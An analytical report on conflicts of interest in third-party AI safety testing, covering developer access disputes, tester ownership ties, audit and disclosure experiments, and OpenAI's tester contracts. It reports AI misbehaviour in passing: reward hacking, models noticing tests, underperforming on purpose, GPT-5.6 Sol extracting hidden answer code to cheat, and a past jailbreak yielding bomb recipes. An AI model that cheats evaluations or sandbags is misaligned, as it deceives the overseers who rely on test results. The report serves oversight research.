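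Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it wouldn't say whether OpenAI still qualified. Safety evaluation is hard to separate from product development. A company that learns how Claude refuses a request about self-harm can use the result to warn the public, improve its own model, or both. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep a competitor from copying its work. But a rule against building competing products also lets a developer decide which rivals may test its models, and it has the most reason to exclude the rivals best equipped to do so.

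There is no sign that Anthropic withdrew access to punish OpenAI for its findings. In June, Anthropic had also cut most of the access of Windsurf, a coding company, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The joint exercise went ahead anyway, and OpenAI pointed out that it hadn't restricted Anthropic's access in return. Still, OpenAI would have needed Anthropic's permission to rerun a disputed test that August, and a tester that depends on such permission has a reason to be polite even if nobody threatens it.

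### Talks about a second round

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that under the proposed terms, each company would get API access to the other's models, and neither would retain the other's data from the tests. Rai cautions that the companies had not presented the deal as complete and that the details could change.

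A binding contract could remove the main weakness of the 2025 arrangement if it stopped either company from ending access after a bad result. The rule on data is harder to judge. It would presumably make it more difficult for a company to train its models on a rival's answers. But if the rule covers full transcripts, testers might have to delete the evidence for their findings, and nobody could later check how they scored an answer. A neutral third party could keep the transcripts instead.

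The proposal covers only models already on sale. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the reported terms, Anthropic could not have examined Astra at that stage. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* contrasts the proposal with plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could let them examine models before release.

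The rivalry has also intensified. Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging on how to manage safety risks while both prepared to sell shares to the public. That increases the temptation to publish a damaging report and the fear of receiving one in return.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the 2025 exercise and the reported talks, possibly because a developer is more likely to agree to an exchange if it expects to do well. In Gray Swan's comparison of reward hacking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News. Reward hacking is only one kind of misbehaviour, but if it is at all typical, voluntary exchanges will tend to miss the models that most need outside testing.

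### Testing a rival without an exchange

A developer can test those models on its own if it has an account and the terms of service allow it. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it included OpenAI's models in its published research on blackmail, and again a year later, when it compared Fable 5 with rivals' models in its response to Amazon's findings.

When Anthropic published the 2026 comparison, OpenAI had no parallel report in which to object. When the testing isn't mutual, the tester also normally faces the rival's filters, so it may not know whether a request failed because the model refused or because a filter blocked it.

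Some one-sided tests never become public. OpenAI's comparison of Claude with its own models before the launch of GPT-5 included safety prompts, but outsiders know about it only because of the dispute over access. A company that regularly tests its rivals can publish the comparisons it wins and keep the others for its product team. Withholding an unfavourable result is harder in an exchange, because the other company may already have seen it.

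Even an honest one-sided test can be biased if the tester developed its attacks on its own models. Anthropic has warned that the scenarios in its own audits often contain details tailored to the models its researchers were working on. If another model misbehaves less often, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

Bowman and colleagues expected coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because the exchanges take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would scale better. Anthropic has since released Petri, which it describes as an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Rivals can run published tests on their own models with the right settings, and governments can run them on every company's models.

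AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has built on Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Its version substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. This addresses a weakness of the 2025 exercise, in which o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. OpenAI was unsure whether they would have behaved the same way if they had not suspected one.

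## Scale AI and other testers with owners or directors tied to a developer

Developers and governments also turn to specialist companies that don't sell a large AI model of their own. Such a company can look independent when it wins a contract, but a developer may later buy a stake in it or put one of the developer's own founders on its board. In February 2025 the US government picked Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data, to test AI models. Meta bought nearly half of the company that June.

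### The government's first outside evaluator

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, made Scale the first outside company it allowed to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's research lab, SEAL, would write the tests with the institute. Developers of any size could then bring their models to Scale.

The role was limited. Testing was voluntary, and a developer could decide afterwards whether to show the government its results. Scale AI listed maths, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but not attacks on safeguards. SEAL did have red-teaming experience, as it had studied attacks in which a person gradually overcomes a model's safeguards over several turns, and had built a stress test for AI systems that browse the web.

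Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about double its previous valuation. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta's shares carry no votes. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025).

It is unclear whether Scale still has its government role. By May 2026 CAISI had signed agreements to test models itself, before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But the institute already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it chose Scale, so the new ones don't show that it dropped Scale because of Meta. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) announced a larger research arm that would work with governments and national research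 institutes, but didn't mention CAISI. Meta's stake didn't deter South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which signed a memorandum of understanding with Scale in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025).

### Meta's rivals pull back

Scale's commercial customers reacted within days of the Meta deal. Google, the largest, planned to cut ties, according to five sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI wanted to leave.

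OpenAI's departure is harder to attribute to Meta's deal with Scale. OpenAI's finance chief said on June 13 that the company would keep using Scale, and six days later *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that it was winding down that work. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI had decided to pull back months earlier, and Scale met only a small fraction of its data needs.

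These companies were buying training data rather than security tests, but their worry applies to both. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototypes of unreleased products, and they feared that Meta could learn their research priorities and plans. A red team that attacks a model before launch needs much the same access. If Google won't send Scale a prototype to label, it is unlikely to send one to red-team, and the government's voluntary scheme gave it no reason to.

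Scale can still test models that its owner's rivals have put on sale, because that takes only an account. But it could lose the chance to find flaws before a model is released to the public.

### What Scale promised

Scale's June 18 statement to customers, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), said that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. It also said that Wang would have no part in daily operations and that company rules included recusal when a director might see sensitive material. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything.

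Outsiders can check only a little of this. Scale cites its SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP certifications, for which outside assessors examine how a company protects its data. These are useful evidence that people without authorized access, including Meta engineers, can't easily reach that data, but they don't cover what a director tells his colleagues at Meta. Board minutes, which would show when Wang left the room, are private.

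Recusal also doesn't address what Wang already knew. Until June 2025 he ran the company that Google and others were sending their prototypes to. He still has a duty to keep their secrets, but he can hardly forget a rival's plans while making Meta's. Lennon and Levinson compared him to any outside director, although few outside directors run the AI division of a company that competes with the firm's biggest customers. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, but Wang's seat on Scale's board makes that less reassuring.

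None of these accounts contains evidence that a customer's secrets reached Meta. Google and the others were acting on the risk of a leak, which was probably reason enough for a company with a prototype to protect.

### Scale's rankings of its owner's models

Scale's ability to test seems to have survived the deal. It introduced 15 new benchmarks in 2025, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025), though some may predate the June deal. Liu (2026) adds that leading developers cite SEAL's benchmarks in their system cards and that OpenAI recommends one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, for testing coding skill. Scale is praising its own work, but system cards are public, so anyone can check the citations.

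Scale does have a conflict of interest, because it now ranks the models of Meta, its part-owner, against those of Meta's competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the group it had set up under Wang (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). By late October, Scale Labs showed 19 rankings on its front page. Muse models led five, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led at least twelve. The front page didn't mention Meta's stake.

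Scale's results show little sign of favoritism toward Meta. One of Meta's five leads, on a test of tool use, is within the margin of error. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 88.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2, each plus or minus about two points.

Meta's Muse models took all three top places in crisis support, finance and law, where somebody has to decide what good advice looks like. Anthropic and OpenAI led every coding ranking, and code is easier to check because it can be run. Meta's models may be better at giving advice, or they may have an advantage that involves no cheating. Meta has bought training data from Scale since 2019, and if the people who write that data share the test-writers' idea of a good answer, Meta's models will have learned that idea in training. Google and OpenAI could have had the same advantage when they were buying more from Scale. This explanation is a guess, but such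 an advantage would bias the ranking even if everyone at Scale scored the answers honestly.

Scale AI keeps some of its test questions private. It designed its original rankings this way so that developers couldn't train on the questions, which is a sound reason, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether anyone at Meta has seen them.

Scale has a rule that a model can appear in a ranking only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. Yet several rankings list successive models from the same company, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Scale doesn't explain this on its front page. It may write new prompts each time, or it may have relaxed the rule. A neutral body could rerun a sample of the private prompts on all the models and publish only the scores.

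Lost access can also strengthen Scale's motive to favor Meta. Each rival that leaves reduces Scale's revenue, so Scale depends more on Meta, which is both an owner and a customer. But governments and businesses pay Scale for results they can believe, and a rigged ranking would put that income at risk.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes software that other companies use to attack their own AI products. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo, and Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* confirms that the company is now part of OpenAI. Promptfoo had 23 employees, and its founders counted more than 350,000 developers who had used the tool and customers at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Many of these users presumably test models that compete with OpenAI's.

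This case differs from Scale's because OpenAI bought a tool. A company can run Promptfoo on its own computers, choose the targets and read the results itself, so it needn't show OpenAI a prototype. But Promptfoo's developers decide which attacks come with the tool. If they were slow to add one that worked especially well on OpenAI's models, thousands of users would get results that made those models look safer than they are, even though no one had tampered with the tests.

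In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting a range of providers and models. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence.

These promises are much easier to check than Scale's. Anyone can compare the code before and after the sale, see whether an attack has disappeared and run the tool on models from several companies. A missing attack is harder to notice if nobody ever wrote it. Outsiders also cannot see how OpenAI handles any confidential material Promptfoo holds from its paying customers.

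The purchase may well improve the tool. Webster and D'Angelo expect access to research on how OpenAI's models work internally, which an outside company would struggle to get. OpenAI is building the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, so businesses using Frontier can test their agents with tools from the company that sold them the platform. This is convenient and will probably catch many faults, but it isn't an outside check. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead, which will bring Promptfoo more users.

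### Gray Swan and OpenAI's safety committee

Gray Swan, the testing company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, is tied to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. On his website, Kolter says he is a co-founder of Gray Swan and its chief technical advisor, and a director of OpenAI who chairs its safety and security committee. That committee can delay the release of a model it considers unsafe.

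He has not hidden any of this, and OpenAI mentioned his Gray Swan role when it appointed him in August 2024. His record doesn't suggest that he would go easy on developers, either. In 2023, he and the team behind Gray Swan bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to provide bomb recipes. The Bradford Era (2024) quotes him in its account of that attack as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing."

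The two jobs still conflict. When Gray Swan tests an OpenAI model, Kolter's company wants to keep OpenAI as a customer, while his committee has to judge whether the model is safe. A bad result found after release would also reflect badly on the committee for allowing the release. When Gray Swan tests a competitor's unreleased model, the competitor has to trust that no information about it reaches a director of OpenAI. An adviser may never see such results, but a customer has no obvious way to confirm that.

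Kolter's website doesn't mention recusal, and it is unclear whether he steps aside when Gray Swan's work comes before the committee. OpenAI handled a similar overlap more openly in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined its boards and Kolter's committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano had been a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, included a note about recusal in its announcement, which gives outsiders a public commitment to hold him to even though they can't check whether he leaves the room.

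On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers "evaluation depth and independence" and findings they can cite in a model card (also called a system card). The page doesn't mention Kolter or OpenAI, so someone who sees Gray Swan's name in a system card and looks up the page won't learn of the tie. A developer that cites the firm could disclose the tie in one sentence beside the result.

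The same page offers safety training for models that anyone can download. Gray Swan can therefore earn money from both testing models and fixing them, which gives it a reason to find flaws regardless of Kolter's position at OpenAI. It also promises customers reproducible transcripts and the raw data from every attempt. Customers can use these records to check whether Gray Swan has exaggerated the flaws, but the public can check only if a customer publishes them.

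### Ties that begin after the test

A sale to a developer can bias an earlier test only if the tester's owners already had a sale in mind, but founders and investors often do. Suppose a small testing company earns $200,000 for attacking a developer's model and has a 10% chance of selling itself to that developer for $300 million. If a damaging report cut the chance to 9%, it would cost the owners $3 million on average, or 15 times the fee. They would have a reason to go easy on the developer long before there was any tie to disclose.

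There is no evidence that Promptfoo or Scale softened a result in the hope of a deal. Testers can also attract a developer's interest by publishing harsh findings. Kolter's team bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards in 2023, and OpenAI appointed him to its board the following year.

The information a tester keeps from earlier work may matter more. A security report can list weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed, and some may carry over to its next model. If the developer shared this information before the tester had an owner in the AI business, it can't take back what the staff remember. Its contract may let it demand that the tester delete the files, but it will usually have to take the tester's word that no copies remain.

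Readers can also go on trusting a ranking because of its record under its old owners. Meta's purchase doesn't make Scale's results from before the talks any less reliable, but the newer results come from a company with a different stake in the outcome, and the two look alike on a page of scores. Scale could mark the date of the purchase on its rankings and label the Muse models as its part-owner's.

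## Experiments on auditor pay and disclosure

No one can know how Scale's rankings would look if Meta had never bought its stake, but researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring the effect of a financial tie. Economists in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then had the pollution measured again. Psychologists in Pittsburgh paid students to mislead each other, and medical researchers compared drug studies by who had funded them.

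### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample its air and water emissions, and report to the plant and the regulator.

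Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over an inaccurate report. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

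The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 on the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- **Choice:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
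- **Retests:** engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew this could happen.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the retests got 52,500 rupees per audit. The worst quarter got 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

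Near the end of the second year, the colleges also retested some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings.

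The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one, so the drop wasn't due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants on the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over a small breach, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore risked the most from an honest audit. The average reduction is somewhat sensitive to a few control plants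 with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant on the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the study to AI, attributes the more accurate audits to payment from a common pool and concludes that companies should ideally not select their auditors or pay them directly. That is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that a common pool would be enough.

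Duflo and colleagues expected some of the changes to fail if made alone. A well-paid auditor could still sell the plant a good report if nobody checked it. Retests alone would do little while plants could choose a lenient auditor.

The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants on the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors on the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a surprise retest at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results, but both suggest that the retests were an important part of the package. That is a problem for AI, where a central pool would be fairly easy to set up but reliable retests would be difficult.

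### Retesting a model instead of a factory

A model is easier to retest than a chimney in one respect, because a chimney's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can store an exact copy of a model and its safeguards and run them again years later. But an outsider usually needs the developer's help to do this, and would need Anthropic's help to repeat Amazon's test of Fable 5.

A retest is also weaker evidence of misreporting by a red team than by a pollution auditor. If a college finds four times the reported dust in the same chimney ten days later, that suggests the auditor misreported it. But a red team that didn't report a jailbreak found by a second team may have hidden it or may never have tried that attack.

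A second team will often miss a jailbreak that the first tester concealed. Suppose a regulator retests a fifth of all clean reports, as in Gujarat, and each retest has a 30% chance of finding the concealed jailbreak. The first tester then has only a 6% chance of being caught (0.2 × 0.3). The jailbreak may never be discovered unless someone uses it and gets noticed. Paying testers for accuracy is difficult for the same reason, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks an accurate tester should have found. A regulator could instead pay for each flaw found, but every tester would then have a reason to count trivial flaws, as a competitor does.

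Planting flaws might work better. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, who proposed secretly changing whatever a monitor is supposed to watch and checking whether the monitor reports the change. A government institute could have a developer weaken one safeguard in a test copy of its model, then record which testers reported the weakness. A tester who couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones would risk getting caught by concealing any flaw. However, the developer would have to keep the secret, which would be hard if the tester were also its largest investor. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them wouldn't prove that a tester could find natural ones.

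Random assignment requires enough competent testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. The firms did a standard job with standard equipment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that AI developers may have only a few auditors to choose from, and that auditors may not be able to meet every testing need. It recommends giving early access to outside auditors the developer didn't select. But a random draw from a small pool could easily pick a competitor, or a team that has never attacked that kind of model.

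The pool might grow if there were steady work. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that a private market will build capacity and a wider range of skills, but says private auditors may get less access to the evidence than a public body would. It also cites the Gujarat study as evidence that the hope of repeat business threatens independence. Frequent random reassignment has a drawback too, because each new tester has to learn the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for complex work such as financial auditing.

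The Gujarat experiment differs most from the cases of Amazon and Microsoft in the kind of tie that creates the conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for fees, and paying them from a central pool removed that dependence. A flat fee would not remove Amazon's stake in Anthropic. The experiment is therefore a good argument for changing who hires and pays a specialist firm such as Gray Swan. When a major shareholder does the testing, the nearest equivalent would be to appoint a different tester.

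Honest reports reduced pollution only because the regulator punished the worst offenders. If a developer can read an honest red-team report and release the model unchanged, better incentives for the tester may improve the report without making the model safer.

### Disclosure made the advice worse

An easier remedy is to leave the tie in place and disclose it to readers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires this disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the idea with jars of coins. The full figures are in Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title.

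The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed the value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

Some advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the jar's true value, which averaged $18.16. In roughly half of the sessions with this conflict of interest, the estimator could read how the adviser was paid in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

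| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators seemed to trust the advice less, as the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50. That increase wasn't statistically significant and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration.

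Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the reader to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Readers find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction, but the warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

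The coin experiment is much better evidence about advisers than about the people they advised. Without disclosure, the conflict of interest hardly hurt the estimators, because most of them undervalued the jars and inflated advice often moved their estimates closer to the true value. The fall in their earnings after disclosure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

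A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided the undervaluation problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of real houses. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested about $255,000.

In 2019, Sunita Sah directly replicated the 2011 work and also found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no effect on recipients' estimates or accuracy, though recipients earned less after disclosure when she combined her data with the original data. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this one attempt, under *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and marks it successful.

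### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can also make advisers more honest. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers how their profession expects them to behave. It reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. Security researchers have strong norms about reporting flaws, so disclosure might make a red team more careful. It might not have that effect on the marketing staff who write up the team's conclusions, because they may not share those norms.

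Three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* suggest that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. A small testing company that had to name its investors beside every result might turn down a developer's money, but Amazon is very unlikely to sell its stake in Anthropic to make a test report look more credible.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But the clients in their experiment were the people who relied on the advice. A red team's client is often the developer whose system is being tested, and in Gujarat, auditors' competition for clients they were auditing rewarded leniency.

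In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is rarely clear in red-teaming, where a tester with several ties may not even have an obvious direction of bias. The students in the coin experiment did badly even though they knew which way their advisers were biased. But those students had almost no other information, while a company choosing an AI model can look for a second test.

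Experts may not adjust for a conflict of interest either. *Study* (Maderer, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon announcement, reports that telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts did not change their recommendations or their ratings of the papers' methods, conclusions or objectivity. This suggests that if Microsoft had disclosed its stake in OpenAI alongside its verdict on GPT-5, many readers would have judged the verdict the same way.

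Disclosure can put pressure on the reader. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that, after an adviser disclosed a conflict, people could trust the advice less yet feel more obliged to follow it, because they knew what the adviser stood to gain. This is probably a bigger problem for a patient advised by a doctor than for a bank reading a system card, but it could still matter when a cloud host's account manager recommends a model to a longstanding customer. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of just revealing them.

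### Who pays for drug studies

These experiments used small payments or a single local market. Medicine offers a much broader comparison, though the funding was not randomly assigned. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

Sponsored studies in the review were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for results on harms was 1.37, but the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to tell whether sponsorship made any difference.

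Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The ratios alone don't establish that, because companies may well choose to fund studies of their most promising products, and honest research on those products would also produce more favorable results.

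Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. This is harder to explain by better drugs, which should produce better results but give researchers no reason to write conclusions that the results don't support. The review couldn't establish how much more effective sponsored products appeared, because the 19 papers on this question reported their data too differently to combine.

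The review lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study: how it frames the question, designs and conducts the research, analyses the data, selects results to report, and words the conclusions. A red team with a conflict of interest has all the same opportunities. For example, Microsoft made a design choice when it compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models. But readers can't use the review's figure of 1.27 to correct a red-team report, because it is an average over many products and sponsors, and drug companies have different incentives from a cloud host that also competes with the developer.

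To measure bias in red-teaming the same way, a researcher would need about 200 reports by independent testers and 200 by interested ones. If half of the independent testers' reports were favourable, and interested testers' reports were 1.27 times as likely to be, those samples would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, investors might get better results because they had invested in safer models. A government institute could avoid that problem by giving interested and independent teams the same models, with the same safeguards and time limit. It could also plant a few flaws in each model and compare how many the two groups reported.

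## Contracts and disclosure standards for outside testers

The Gujarat researchers could rewrite the auditors' terms because a court had already ordered the audits. In AI, the developer usually writes the testers' terms. Most of these contracts are secret, but OpenAI has published parts of its contracts.

### OpenAI's published terms

In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment. Some organisations test a model with their own methods and draw their own conclusions. Others review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the work. Experts try the model on tasks from their field and answer a survey. OpenAI treats red-teaming as separate from these, so its red-teamers may work under different terms.

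By default, assessors get models that OpenAI intends to release or considers ready for production. When a question required more access, OpenAI has also given them early versions, models with fewer safeguards, and direct access to a model's reasoning, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI doesn't promise assessors a minimum amount of time for testing.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline payment. It states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an assessor may still hope to be hired again, as Gujarat's auditors did.

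The strictest terms concern publication. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this is to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpt it published doesn't limit its approval to those purposes. Testers may use their work for noncommercial research or education, but they need written permission to reveal confidential information and OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure.

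The excerpts define confidential information broadly. The definition covers the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so a tester can't freely disclose those terms. It also covers anything the tester made or discovered using a model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Testers often work on early versions that are never released, so their findings could stay confidential even after the final model launches.

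Another excerpt, apparently from a different contract, is less restrictive. It exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version from confidentiality, even if OpenAI hasn't approved the publication. Most other information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI's approval or guarantees the right to publish an adverse finding, though the full contracts may do both. A developer with no deadline can delay a damaging report until customers have chosen the model, without ever refusing permission to publish it.

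OpenAI can also limit a tester by defining the job narrowly. In 2025 it asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, to review its study of whether criminals could make gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, dangerous by retraining it. According to METR (2025), a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, called for better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities or for more tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. A recommendation that needed a month's work was therefore out of scope, however serious the problem it addressed. OpenAI says it recorded which of METR's 17 recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

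### METR refuses the fee but signs the agreement

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, has described one drawback of this policy. METR needs staff who understand the latest safety research, so it has to compete for them with the companies it assesses.

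METR is still bound by the developer's other terms when it declines the fee. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and a version with the guardrails off. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was only about confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

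The report that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said none of the figures was robust. OpenAI's approval of a report with these findings is some evidence that it uses its veto narrowly, but readers see only the reports that OpenAI has approved.

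A list of what the developer removed can help readers see what kind of evidence is missing. After METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who works there, wrote that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected the conclusions, though readers have to trust him on that.

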